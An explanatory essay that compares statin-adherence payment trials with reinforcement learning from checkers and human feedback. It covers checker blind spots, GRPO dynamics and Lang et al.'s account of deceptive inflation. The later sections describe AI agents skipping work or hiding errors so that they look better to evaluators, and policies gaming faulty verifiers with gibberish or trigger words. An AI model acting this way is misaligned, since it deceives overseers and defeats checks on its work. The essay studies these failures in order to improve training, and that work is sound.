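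Interviews after the first trial fit this explanation. Barankay and colleagues found that patients in the paid groups could describe the bottle in detail, but few could explain how they had earned money. The researchers concluded that the rewards had led some patients to focus on the container. The interviews took place more than six months after the payments ended, so some patients may have forgotten the rules.

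### Other explanations for the same results

Several other factors could explain some or all of these results. Neither trial tested patients for the drug itself. The last column of the table shows what such tests would probably have found if done on randomly chosen days.

| Explanation | What it would explain | What drug tests would have found |
|---|---|---|
| Control patients took pills from their own containers | More openings in the paid groups without lower cholesterol, and a larger fall among controls at equal openings | Equal shares of positive tests, with many positives among controls who hadn't opened the bottle |
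| Paid patients opened the bottle without taking the pill | The same results | Equal shares of positive tests, with many negatives among paid patients who had opened the bottle |
| Paid patients took more pills, but too few to change cholesterol much | More openings without a clear cholesterol difference | Slightly more positive tests in the paid groups |
| Paid patients took more pills but neglected diet or exercise | More openings without lower cholesterol, and a larger fall among controls at equal openings | More positive tests in the paid groups |
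| Regression to the mean | The large fall in every group | No difference between groups |
| Doctors prescribed more or stronger statins | The large fall in every group | No difference between groups |

Regression to the mean is the tendency of an unusually high reading to be followed by a more ordinary one. Patients qualified for these trials partly because a recent test had found high cholesterol, so many would have had a lower result next time even if nothing had changed. Their doctors may also have responded to the high reading with a stronger prescription. Barankay and colleagues checked the health records of eligible patients who never joined the trial and found that these patients' LDL had fallen by an average of 31 mg/dL in six months. Most of the improvement therefore seems unrelated to the bottle or the money.

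Randomization should spread both effects evenly across the groups, so they can't easily explain why the paid groups did no better than the controls. If doctors had given more of the stronger prescriptions to control patients, that could have hidden a benefit from the payments. Reese and colleagues couldn't collect good data on changes in statin treatment, but researchers in an earlier trial could.

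*Effect of Financial Incentives to Physicians, Patients, or Both on Lipid Levels* (2015) describes a trial of 1,503 patients in four groups. Patients in one group were entered in a daily lottery for taking their statins, which an electronic pill bottle monitored. In another, doctors earned money when their patients met cholesterol goals. A third group split the same sum between doctors and patients, and the fourth was a control group. LDL fell by 25.1 mg/dL in both the patient lottery group and the control group. Troxel, who had worked on the trial, said in a panel discussion that new or stronger statin prescriptions became significantly more common only in the groups where doctors could earn money (Little, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Troxel, *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, 2019). Extra prescribing in the control group is therefore unlikely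 to have hidden a benefit of the patient lottery.

The same trial contains some evidence that extra openings can be extra doses. LDL fell by 33.6 mg/dL when doctors and patients shared the money, compared with 27.9 when only doctors could earn it. Prescribing increased in both groups, but bottle openings rose above the control level only in the shared group. If patients had just moved their usual pills into the bottle, the two groups should have had similar drops in LDL. This isn't conclusive, because doctors in the shared group may have prescribed more statins, and the published comparisons are with the control group rather than between these two groups.

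A real but small improvement in pill-taking is hard to rule out. In the first Pennsylvania trial, the adjustment for openings implies that a 17-point difference in openings went with a difference of roughly 4 mg/dL in LDL. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 mg/dL, so they could easily have missed the benefit even if every extra opening was an extra dose. At the same rate, the 13-point increase in the second trial would lower LDL by about 3 mg/dL, close to the 3.1 that Reese and colleagues found. The rate may be too low, though, because if a cap misses many doses, its record will be more weakly related to cholesterol than the doses are.

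The control patients may also have taken more pills than usual because they knew about the monitoring. Asch, Troxel and colleagues (2016), in a research brief on the earlier trial with the same title, note that the trial had no control group without electronic bottles. Troxel recalled that control patients had liked the bottles and felt the researchers were benevolently watching over them. If monitoring alone raised adherence, the payments would have had less room to improve it.

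Reese and colleagues found little sign that patients had neglected the rest of their health. They checked blood pressure in 458 patients with hypertension and long-term blood sugar in 177 with diabetes, and the typical change was close to zero in every group. But a patient could eat somewhat worse without visibly changing either measure, and the researchers had no good data on diet or exercise.

Cholesterol levels can't show whether patients moved their pills into the bottle or opened it without taking a pill, because in both cases openings rise while the number of doses stays the same. Unannounced blood or urine tests for the drug could distinguish the two, much as urine tests did for the Indian phone system. Researchers would need to test patients in every group, including on days when the cap recorded nothing. They would also need to track what patients ate to find out whether a change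 in diet had canceled out the benefit of extra pills.

Another approach is to exclude pillbox users. A 119-patient trial of electronic caps and payments, listed in a registry run by the software company Veeva, excluded people who said they used a day-of-the-week pill bottle. Excluding them makes the records easier to interpret, but the results can't show what would happen to pillbox users in a real payment program.

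### The case for paying for outcomes

Outcome payments leave patients free to choose their own method. A patient doesn't lose money for using a pillbox or earn any just for opening the bottle. Reese and colleagues add that cholesterol is a step closer than pill-taking to the heart attacks and deaths that doctors want to prevent.

The main drawback of paying for cholesterol results is delay. Cholesterol takes weeks to respond to a change in behavior, and patients in the trial were tested only every three months. Someone who misses a payment learns that the result wasn't good enough but not what to do differently. A daily lottery gives feedback the next day, which matters if patients skip their statins because the benefits seem remote.

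Paying for outcomes can also reward luck. LDL in the control group fell by about 37 mg/dL without any payment for it, so much of the money paid to the cholesterol group probably went to patients whose levels would have fallen anyway.

The payment rule could also stop rewarding patients who were still taking every pill. To earn $126, a patient's LDL had to fall by at least 10 mg/dL in three months. A fall of 20 or more counted for two quarters if the patient maintained it. Suppose a patient's LDL fell by 25 mg/dL in the first quarter and then stayed level. As the rule reads, she would earn $252 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second. The median payment in this group was also $252, compared with $445 in the openings group.

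The trial doesn't show that outcome payments work better. Some subgroups had larger differences, such as patients with incomes under $50,000, whose LDL fell by 42.2 mg/dL with outcome payments and 27.8 in the control group. But the researchers examined six sets of subgroups across three payment schemes, so some apparently significant differences could easily have arisen by chance. Reese and colleagues treat these results as ideas for future research.

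### Later trials

BETTER-BP, a more recent blood pressure trial, had a similar result. NYU Langone Health (2025) reported that 400 patients at New York clinics received electronic bottles, and about two-thirds of them could win $5 to $50 in a daily lottery if they had opened the bottle the day before. Over six months, 71% of the lottery group opened the bottle on at least 80% of days, compared with 34% of the control group. Systolic blood pressure fell by 6.7 mm Hg in the lottery group and 5.8 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After the lottery ended, patients largely stopped opening the bottle so regularly.

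The trial's lead researcher discussed it further in a slide presentation, *Behavioral Economics and Medication Adherence for Hypertension* (Dodson, 2026). The patients took between five and six medicines on average, but the bottle held only one. Anyone who normally kept all their pills together had to store one medicine separately to qualify for the lottery. A patient who left it with the others and took it would still get a text beginning "You missed your medication yesterday" if her lottery number came up.

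Dodson told NYU Langone Health that it was unclear whether patients had opened the bottles without taking the pills, or whether other medicines or habits had affected their blood pressure. His slides list the use of an electronic monitor "rather than chemical testing" as a limitation. Nearly half of the patients took more than one blood pressure drug, so even if they took the monitored drug more reliably, their blood pressure might have changed only slightly. The lottery group also received daily text messages, while the control group didn't, so some of the extra openings may have come from the messages instead of the money.

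The 2026 gamification pilot by Fanaroff and colleagues doesn't show the same pattern, because its rewards didn't raise recorded adherence. It measured adherence by text-message replies instead of bottles, and the prize was points in a game. Patients reported taking their medicines on about 80% of days in the game group and 79% in the control group. The game had no clear benefit for blood pressure or cholesterol either. The pilot had only 43 of its planned 84 patients, so it couldn't rule out modest effects. It also provides little evidence about what happens when patients can earn money by changing containers.

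Fanaroff and colleagues also describe trials in which payments didn't increase recorded adherence. Small daily incentives didn't lead patients to open electronic bottles of aspirin or warfarin more often. A program that offered heart attack survivors a lottery and social support didn't significantly improve adherence or reduce further vascular events.

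## Why a learner shifts to the route the sensor can see

A statin patient can read the rules of a payment program and decide to move her pills into the monitored bottle. Training can produce a similar shift in a language model that has no information about how its checker works. If the checker recognizes one method of solving a problem more reliably than another, training can favor that method even when the other is more often right.

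### When the better route earns less

Start with a sensor whose errors depend only on whether the work is valid. Youden's J is then the gap between the average rewards for valid and invalid work, so a route's average reward is

false-positive rate + J × true success rate

The invented bottle cap has a false-positive rate of 10% and a J of 0.75, so a route that succeeds 60% of the time earns an average reward of 0.55 per attempt, and one that succeeds 90% of the time earns 0.775. The errors narrow the gap from 0.30 to 0.225, but the better route still earns more whenever J is above zero.

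Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies for RLVR. They grouped a model's possible answers to a question into a few recurring approaches, each either correct or incorrect, and calculated how training shifts probability among them. Incorrect answers die out when J is positive, take over when it is negative, and show no systematic change when it is zero. Halving J from 1 to 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps needed but doesn't change the final result. In experiments on writing Python code, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as the theory predicts. However, the errors in these experiments were random flips of the reward, so they affected every correct approach equally.

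Suppose instead that the checker rejects correct answers from one route more often than from another. Route A gives a correct answer 60% of the time, and the checker accepts 95% of its correct answers. Route B is correct 90% of the time, but the checker accepts only 30% of its correct answers, perhaps because B usually ends in a notation that the checker can't parse. The checker never accepts a wrong answer. A receives an average reward of 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57 per attempt, and B receives 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27. B would receive more reward than A only if the checker accepted more than 63% of B's correct answers (0.57 / 0.90).

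J is positive on both routes here, at 0.95 and 0.30, and it is also positive overall. A researcher who measured only the checker's overall J would therefore expect training to go well. The next table shows what happens as the policy moves toward A.

| Share of attempts using A | Recorded success | True success | Sensitivity | Wrong-rejection share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 87% | 34% | 81% |
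| 50% | 42% | 75% | 56% | 57% |
| 90% | 54% | 63% | 86% | 20% |
| 100% | 57% | 60% | 95% | 7% |

Recorded success nearly doubles while true success falls by almost a third. The checker also appears to get more accurate, though it hasn't changed, because the policy has stopped producing the correct answers that the checker misses. In an audit of answers rejected at the end of training, only 7% would be correct.

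The table pessimistically assumes that the policy never gets better at A. If training raised A's success rate to 90%, the blind spot would only have slowed learning. Egashira and colleagues found roughly this when their checker rejected correct answers in a common format. The model learned to avoid the format and ended up about as accurate as with a clean checker. The damage lasts when the visible route has a lower maximum success rate or takes more resources to use.

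### Why a zero acts as a penalty

It might seem that an unrewarded answer should simply have no effect on training. In most current RLVR it does have one, because the training method compares each answer with others to the same question. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers, the checker scores them, and the software calculates an "advantage" for each:

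advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

In a group of eight attempts, two might be correct by route A, four correct by route B and two wrong. If the checker has a 30% chance of accepting each route B answer, it will reject all four about a quarter of the time. When that happens, two of the eight rewards are 1, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43.

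| Attempts | Reward with the blind spot | Advantage | Reward from a perfect checker | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct by A | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Four correct by B | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Two wrong | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.73 |

Because of the blind spot, training pushes the B answers down as strongly as it should push them up. The wrong answers receive only a third of the penalty they should. Two thirds of the total downward push in this group falls on correct answers.

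The zeros are harmful only because other answers in the group scored higher. If the checker had rejected all eight answers, the mean and every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the question. Gupta and Joshi describe a variant of GRPO, DAPO, that discards such groups. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, skips the division by the standard deviation. With Dr. GRPO, the advantages in the example would be +0.75 and −0.25, so the B answers would still lose probability.

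In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained three models on mathematics problems using only penalties for incorrect answers. The models improved, often by as much as they did with full GRPO training. The researchers found that penalizing an answer moves its probability to other answers that were already plausible under the model. This works well when the penalized answer was wrong, but if it was a correct answer by route B, the penalty moves probability toward route A and toward whatever mistakes the model was already likely to make.

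B could survive if the policy learns to write B's answers in a form that the checker accepts. Advantages within a group sum to zero, so a group consisting only of B answers does little to change B's total probability. It mostly moves probability among versions of B, and if the accepted 30% share some feature, such as a readable notation, the policy can learn to use it. However, *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a theoretical analysis of GRPO and two related methods, finds that probability moves faster between strategies than among the variants of one strategy. By that reasoning, the policy could abandon B before it learns to use the accepted form.

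### How a route disappears

When half of the attempts use B, a group of eight contains about one accepted B answer on average. When B's share falls to 10%, an accepted B answer appears about once in five groups. At 1%, it appears about once in 46 groups, and 92% of groups contain no B answers, accepted or not.

Penalties for B become rarer at the same rate, so B may decline slowly once it is rare, but it is also hard to recover. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) shows in an idealized model that as a correct type of solution becomes rare, both its chance of appearing in a sample and its expected effect on training approach zero. The timing of a repair therefore matters. If someone replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one when B's share was 1%, only about one group in thirteen would contain a B answer to reward.

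A route can also disappear when the checker is perfect. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the usual RLVR objective gives the same score to every policy that always answers correctly, whether it uses ten correct methods equally or only one. The objective therefore does nothing to preserve variety. In Rad and colleagues' model, small differences then grow until the correct method that was most probable at the start crowds out the others.

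d'Aliberti and colleagues observed this narrowing in practice. They built puzzles with several valid solutions and a checker that accepts all of them and identifies which one the model found. After training a model with three billion parameters, they found less variety among its correct solutions in 14 of 15 comparisons. On one set of Python problems, the number that the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 to as few as 22. So the loss of a route isn't proof of a blind spot. What a blind spot can do is decide which route wins, and in the two-route example it picks the less accurate one.

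Engineers can encourage a policy to explore, for instance by sampling more answers or making the sampling more random. This helps if a route is accurate and visible but the policy rarely tries it. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, even an extreme checker that rejected every correct answer in English didn't stop learning, because the models occasionally produced outputs that got past it and then learned from them. But exploration doesn't change what a route earns. Trying B a thousand more times only confirms more precisely that it earns 0.27. Exploration also can't help if a checker rejects everything in some domain, because there is no accepted answer to find. Rad and colleagues add that training can't create an approach that the policy has zero probability of producing at the start.

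Drawing more samples from a finished model doesn't reliably recover lost routes either. d'Aliberti and colleagues sampled OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 512 times on each of a set of Python problems. The problems had several hundred valid outputs on average, and the model produced between one and four of them.

Their remedy stores one accepted example of each distinct solution and keeps training on all the stored examples equally often. In their idealized analysis, a stored solution can no longer disappear, and in their experiments the method raised accuracy and variety at three model sizes. It might well preserve route B, because a single accepted answer is enough to store it. But it can't help a route that the checker never accepts, like that of the patient who takes every pill from her own box. It also requires a checker that can tell different solutions apart.

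Many training setups include a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Gupta and Joshi report that, with such a penalty, the dynamics that Rad and colleagues describe settle at a mixture rather than an extreme. B might then keep some share of the attempts, although the reward would still disfavor it. Gupta and Joshi consider theory the largest gap in the field, because existing analysis covers random errors but not errors that depend on the response and that a policy can exploit. The two-route model shows how the shift can happen, but it can't predict how large the shift will be in a real training run.

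### When the evaluator has to guess

In the examples so far, the scoring rule counts a missing sensor signal as failure. A human evaluator who sees only part of the work may be more generous or more suspicious than this rule, and the policy will adapt to that evaluator's tendency.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, human evaluators compare pairs of outputs, software infers from their choices how much reward each output deserves, and training steers the model toward outputs with higher inferred reward. Lang and colleagues assume that an evaluator sees only certain observations, such as a log file, forms a belief about what happened, and usually prefers whichever sequence of events seems better under that belief.

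Each sequence has a true return, which is the total reward it deserves. It also has an observation return, which is what the evaluator would expect it to be worth after seeing the observations. If the observation return is too high, the difference is the overestimation error, and if it is too low, the difference is the underestimation error. Averaged over everything a policy does, this gives

observation return = true return + overestimation error − underestimation error

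Lang and colleagues use these quantities to define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy, normally the truly best one.

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher overestimation error and a higher observation return than the reference.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower underestimation error and a lower true return than the reference.

The second name, overjustification, comes from psychology, where it describes people coming to depend on an outside reward to keep working on a task. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour each week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and leave the rest of the hour for planning. If the student spends the whole hour on details, the adviser is better informed, but they have wasted time they could have spent planning.

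The move from route B to route A fits the definition of overjustification because it reduces the average underestimation error from 0.63 per attempt to 0.03 but also reduces true success from 90% to 60%. A patient who moves her pills into a monitored bottle also reduces the underestimation error. If she loses nothing of value, she has just made her behavior easier to verify. The change counts as overjustification only if she does lose something of value, such as a routine that kept her from forgetting doses.

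According to the main theorem, if a policy is optimal under standard RLHF but not under the true objective, and the truly optimal policy is not optimal under RLHF, then the RLHF policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the equation above. The RLHF policy has a higher observation return but a lower true return than the truly optimal policy, so it must have a higher overestimation error, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower underestimation error, which is overjustification.

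The theorem requires deterministic observations, meaning the same state always produces the same observation. Different states may still look identical, as they do with a silent cap. Lang and colleagues need this condition to show that standard RLHF, given unlimited comparisons, learns the observation return. The theorem would not cover a cap whose faulty radio randomly fails to report openings.

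### Installing NumPy without a trace

One of their examples closely resembles the silent pill bottle. An AI agent has installed the programming language Python and can now install NumPy, a library for numerical work. The evaluator sees only the log. By default, the installer logs only errors, so a successful installation adds nothing to the log. The agent can add a "verbose" setting that records success too, but the evaluator dislikes the clutter. Or the agent can skip NumPy, which leaves the same log as a silent success.

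In the version Lang and colleagues simulated, the installation works half the time. A silent success is worth 5 points, a success with a verbose log is worth 4, and a failure is worth −1. The table gives each policy's average return, excluding the points for Python, which are the same for all three. The skeptical evaluator puts the chance that silence means a successful installation at 10%, and the trusting one puts it at 90%.

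| Policy | True return | Observation return, skeptical evaluator | Observation return, trusting evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install silently | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install with a verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The silent installation is the best option, but it doesn't look best to the evaluator at any level of trust, because skipping the work produces the same log with no risk of a visible failure. Training with the skeptical evaluator selects the verbose log, which is overjustification, while training with the trusting one selects skipping the work, which is deceptive inflation. The switch happens when the evaluator's trust passes 30%. Telling evaluators to be more charitable about silence would therefore only replace overjustification with deceptive inflation.

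Skipping NumPy for the trusting evaluator also counts as overjustification under the formal definitions, because it lowers the true return and removes the small underestimation error that silent installations had caused. The definition is therefore broader than the everyday idea of going to unnecessary lengths to prove oneself.

An evaluator's suspicion can also lead an agent to attempt work it should have skipped. In a second example, the agent installs drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on the card. It can log any errors or hide them. If the installation has only a 10% chance of working, the best policy is to stop after the drivers, for a true return of 1. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure will mark that policy down. Standard RLHF then selects attempting the installation and logging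 any errors, with a true return of −2.5, because the evaluator prefers a visible failure to silence that probably hides one.

### Modeling what the evaluator believes

The standard method goes wrong partly because it assumes that the evaluator saw everything. Lang and colleagues asked how much of the true return function the software could recover if it knew exactly what the evaluator believed after each observation. Sometimes it could recover all of it. In other cases, several return functions would lead the evaluator to make the same choices, so no amount of feedback could reveal which was right. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity.

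Mathematically, the ambiguity is the set of changes to the return function that could arise from giving states different rewards and that average to zero under the evaluator's belief for every possible observation. Such changes exist in the CUDA example, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had set errors to be hidden. The feedback therefore depends only on the average value of the two cases. The software could add a large amount to the value of success with errors hidden, subtract enough from the value of success with errors logged to keep the average the same, and still predict every choice correctly. A policy trained on that return function would hide its errors.

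In the NumPy example, the only uncertainty is whether silence means a successful installation or no attempt. Other logs show the value of skipping the installation, so the software can calculate the value of a silent success from the average.

This calculation works only if the evaluator allows some chance that silence means success. If the evaluator treats silence as proof that no work was done, the feedback never includes the value of a silent success, and the software can't recover it. The statin program's scoring rule treated silence this way, so no one could learn from its records alone what a pill from another container was worth, however carefully they modeled the rule.

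Lang and colleagues tested the idea in four small simulations. An artificial evaluator compared all 28 pairs of possible event sequences, and the software learned a reward for each state, either by the standard method or by one that modeled the evaluator's belief.

| Situation | Truly best policy | Standard RLHF | With the belief modeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of working, evaluator 50% sure that silence hides a failure | Install and log errors | Install and hide errors | Install and hide errors |
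| CUDA, 10% chance of working, evaluator 90% sure that silence hides a failure | Stop after the drivers | Install and log errors | Stop after the drivers |
| NumPy, trusting evaluator | Install silently | Skip | Install silently |
| NumPy, skeptical evaluator | Install silently | Install with a verbose log | Install silently |

Modeling the belief helped in three of the four cases. It made no difference in the first, which Lang and colleagues attribute to the ambiguity. Their theory also predicts ambiguity in the second case, and they attribute that success to luck. The reliable successes are therefore the two NumPy cases.

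These results are a proof of concept in tiny environments where the researchers specified the evaluator's beliefs. Real beliefs differ from person to person, and nobody forms a belief about the entire state of a complicated computer system. Lang and colleagues suggest modeling what people expect about the few features that matter for the reward. They also prove that a small mistake about the evaluator's belief causes only a small mistake in the inferred return when there is no ambiguity. But modeling the belief can be risky when ambiguity remains, and they constructed a case in which some return functions that fit the feedback perfectly lead to worse behavior than the standard method does.

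Other proposed remedies don't depend on modeling beliefs. A developer could combine many partial observations with a few full ones, which take more resources to collect, or let the evaluator question the system about what happened. Questioning works only if the answers are reliable, and getting reliable answers is an unsolved problem.

### Effort moves to what an employer can measure

Economists described a similar problem among human workers decades earlier. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) begin with a dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to focus on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a bonus also affects where workers direct their attention, which matters whenever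 a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them.

In the model, a worker divides effort among tasks, and effort is a burden to the worker. The employer can't observe the effort but receives a noisy measure of some of the results, and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for each measured unit. The worker knows this contract and chooses the effort that best balances pay against the burden. The employer anticipates that choice when setting the bonus.

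For a teacher with one measurable task and one that can't be measured at all, the best bonus rate is

(B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are how much the school gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. The C terms describe how effort on each task makes further effort on either one more burdensome for the teacher. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured effort the teacher drops for each extra unit of measured effort. The denominator reduces the bonus if the measurement is noisy (σ²) and the teacher dislikes risk (r).

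If the test is perfectly accurate, the denominator is 1. Suppose an extra hour on basic skills is worth $30 to the school but displaces half an hour of work on creative thinking, which is worth $40 an hour. The best bonus is then $30 − $20 = $10 an hour. Improving the test's accuracy can't raise the bonus above $10, because the reduction comes from the creative work that the test doesn't measure. If teaching one skill makes it easier to teach the other, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be higher than $30.

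Sometimes it is best to offer no bonus for the part of a job that can be measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail. They assume that the builder finds an hour spent on either equally tiring, and that the job is worthless without attention to detail. Any bonus for speed would then draw all the builder's effort into speed, so the homeowner should pay a fixed price. This holds even if the builder doesn't mind risk, but only if the builder is willing to do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and to divide that work as the homeowner prefers.

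The unmeasured task in this model is a separate job that the employer also wants done, but the two routes in the earlier example lead to the same result, so switching routes does harm only if the new one is less accurate or uses more resources. The bigger differences are in how the shift happens. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume someone who understands the pay rule, bears the burden of effort and picks the best response. Gradient training, the step-by-step adjustment of a policy toward higher reward, requires none of this. The policy shifts because some of its sampled outputs happened to score above others. Where it ends up depends partly on which outputs were common at the start, so it may never find the route with the highest reward.

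If an employer drops a badly designed bonus, a teacher who still remembers how to teach creative thinking can return to it the next day. But a policy that has almost stopped using route B may rarely produce an example for the corrected reward to reinforce.

A fixed wage doesn't carry over to training either. It works for the builder because he is willing to do a decent job without a bonus. In group-relative training, the equivalent would be giving every answer the same reward. All the advantages would be zero, so the policy wouldn't drift toward the visible route, but it also wouldn't learn anything from the reward.

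## Correct answers that automatic checkers reject

The two-route example used invented acceptance rates of 95% and 30%, but researchers have measured gaps almost as wide in real checkers. These accept most correct answers to standard mathematics problems but can reject more than half of the correct answers in general science. When checkers rejected their correct answers, some models changed only how they wrote, while others ended up solving fewer problems.

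### Where a correct answer goes missing

*xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides an answer checker's work into extracting the final answer from a response and comparing it with a reference answer. Before comparing the answers, most checkers also normalize them, or convert them to a standard form. Suppose a question asks for the probability of drawing a red marble from a bag of 36 marbles, 12 of them red, and the reference answer is 1/3.

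A checker has to extract the final answer from a response before it can compare it, and this step can fail. Many training prompts include an instruction to put the final answer in a box, a piece of formula markup, and the checker searches for that box. If the model ends with "so the probability is 1/3" and no box, a strict checker finds nothing to compare. A looser one might take the last number in the response, but in a long response that number may be an intermediate result or part of an abandoned attempt.

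If a model gives 12/36 as its final answer and the reference answer is 1/3, the outcome depends on how the checker normalizes answers. A checker that only strips stray spaces will reject 12/36, while one that also simplifies fractions will accept it. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists four operations for mathematical answers: repairing small syntax errors, unifying the notation, simplifying the algebra and making the units consistent. Rejecting 12/36 would be correct if the question had asked for a fraction in lowest terms.

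Some correct answers get through extraction and normalization but fail the comparison. A model that writes "un tercio", Spanish for one third, has the right probability, but a program that compares formulas can't interpret it. Chen and colleagues note that rule-based checkers also struggle to match the English "one hundred" with 100.

The reference can also be incomplete. If a question asks for a number whose square is 9 and the answer key lists only 3, the checker will reject −3 even if its other stages work. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as bad training labels. Of these, 16.4% were correct but had been marked wrong because the reference was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

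A checker that works well on one type of question may be useless on another. Chen and colleagues tested six rule-based checkers on labeled responses from 15 language models, including some responses that the researchers had reworded or reformatted. Math-Verify, a widely used checker from Hugging Face, did best on mathematics, where it gave the right verdict 87% of the time. On classification questions, such as identifying the sentiment of a sentence, it didn't recognize a single correct answer. This isn't surprising for a checker built for mathematics, but a training program that used it on a mixture of questions would give every correct classification a reward of zero.

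### How much the rules miss

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based checkers commonly used in training. They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets and collected responses from several language models. GPT-4o judged whether each final answer matched the reference. Two people checked 1,000 of its judgments and agreed closely with them.

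The table gives each checker's sensitivity on responses from the strongest model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The last column comes from a further test on WebInstruct-Verified, a dataset covering subjects such as physics and finance.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
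| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

Precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct, was at least 98% in every case, but the rules also rejected some correct answers. In one example, the reference answer used the symbol for the number of ways to choose 4 items from n, and the model wrote out the equivalent formula, n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. In another, the reference answer was π/4 and the model answered 45°.

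Huang and colleagues emphasize the VERL checker's average sensitivity of 86% on mathematics, but VERL mostly compares strings of characters. The other two checkers can interpret formulas, and they average 92% and 93%. These figures don't count correct answers that were rejected because the reference was incomplete, since GPT-4o judged each answer against the same reference as the checkers.

Most rejections in mathematics were justified. Roughly one in six of the answers that Math-Verify rejected was correct, judging by the random-guessing baseline that Huang and colleagues report for those answers. For the Indian phone system, nearly four in five rejections were wrong.

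The rule-based checkers did much worse on general science. Even the best one missed 42% of correct answers, probably because answers in these subjects take more varied forms. The checkers also missed a larger share of correct answers as the responding models became stronger. Huang and colleagues think this is because stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers are more complicated. If they are right, then unlike in the two-route example, the miss rate could rise during training as the model starts to solve problems whose answers the rules can't match.

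### Replacing the rules or backing them up

A language model can recognize that 45° equals π/4 without a hand-written rule. Huang and colleagues first tried a small DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters as the only checker. On the DeepScaleR responses, its sensitivity was 77%, compared with 94% for Math-Verify, partly because small models can overthink easy cases. The model worked better when it checked only the answers that Math-Verify had rejected. This combination reached 97% sensitivity, and precision stayed near 99%.

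Next, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with different checkers. The backup is the small DeepSeek model in the first row of the table and general-verifier, a published model trained to check answers, in the other two. The last column gives the results with a backup that they had trained themselves. All scores are percentages, and those in the first two rows are averages over six mathematics tests.

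| Training data | Test | Before training | Rules only | Rules and backup | Rules and self-trained backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Mathematics | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.3 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | Mathematics | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | Graduate-level science | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

The model learned a great deal from the rules alone, even though they rejected some correct answers. Adding a good backup checker raised scores by another two to four points, with the largest gain in science, where the rules rejected the most correct answers. On DeepScaleR, the backup checker took 25.7% more training time, but longer training with the rules alone didn't match its results, so the wrong rejections seem to have lowered the final result as well as slowed progress. *TinyV* (2025) likewise reports faster learning and better final performance after reducing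 false negatives.

In Huang and colleagues' tests on fixed responses, the self-trained backup was more accurate than the DeepSeek model it was based on. It was meant to correct false negatives, but it introduced false positives that the policy learned to exploit during training. After about 450 steps on DeepScaleR, the recorded reward jumped while GPT-4o's grades for the same policy fell. Many responses had become a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long run of gibberish. The table reports the best point of each run, so the 55.6 doesn't reflect the collapse that followed.

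### What models wrote instead

Real checkers make many kinds of errors at once, so it's hard to tell which one caused a change in the model. Egashira and colleagues avoided this problem by training models on sums of long decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can grade these sums perfectly, so the researchers could add one kind of error at a time and still track the model's true accuracy. They trained two models for 500 steps each, with four attempts at every question.

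One faulty checker rejected correct answers if the response contained the markup that opens a displayed formula. Another rejected them if the response lacked this markup, although the prompt hadn't asked for it. The table compares final accuracy on 500 new questions for these and other checker errors. Before training, the models got about 21% and 16% right.

| Checker's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
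|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects correct answers with the markup | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers without the markup | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

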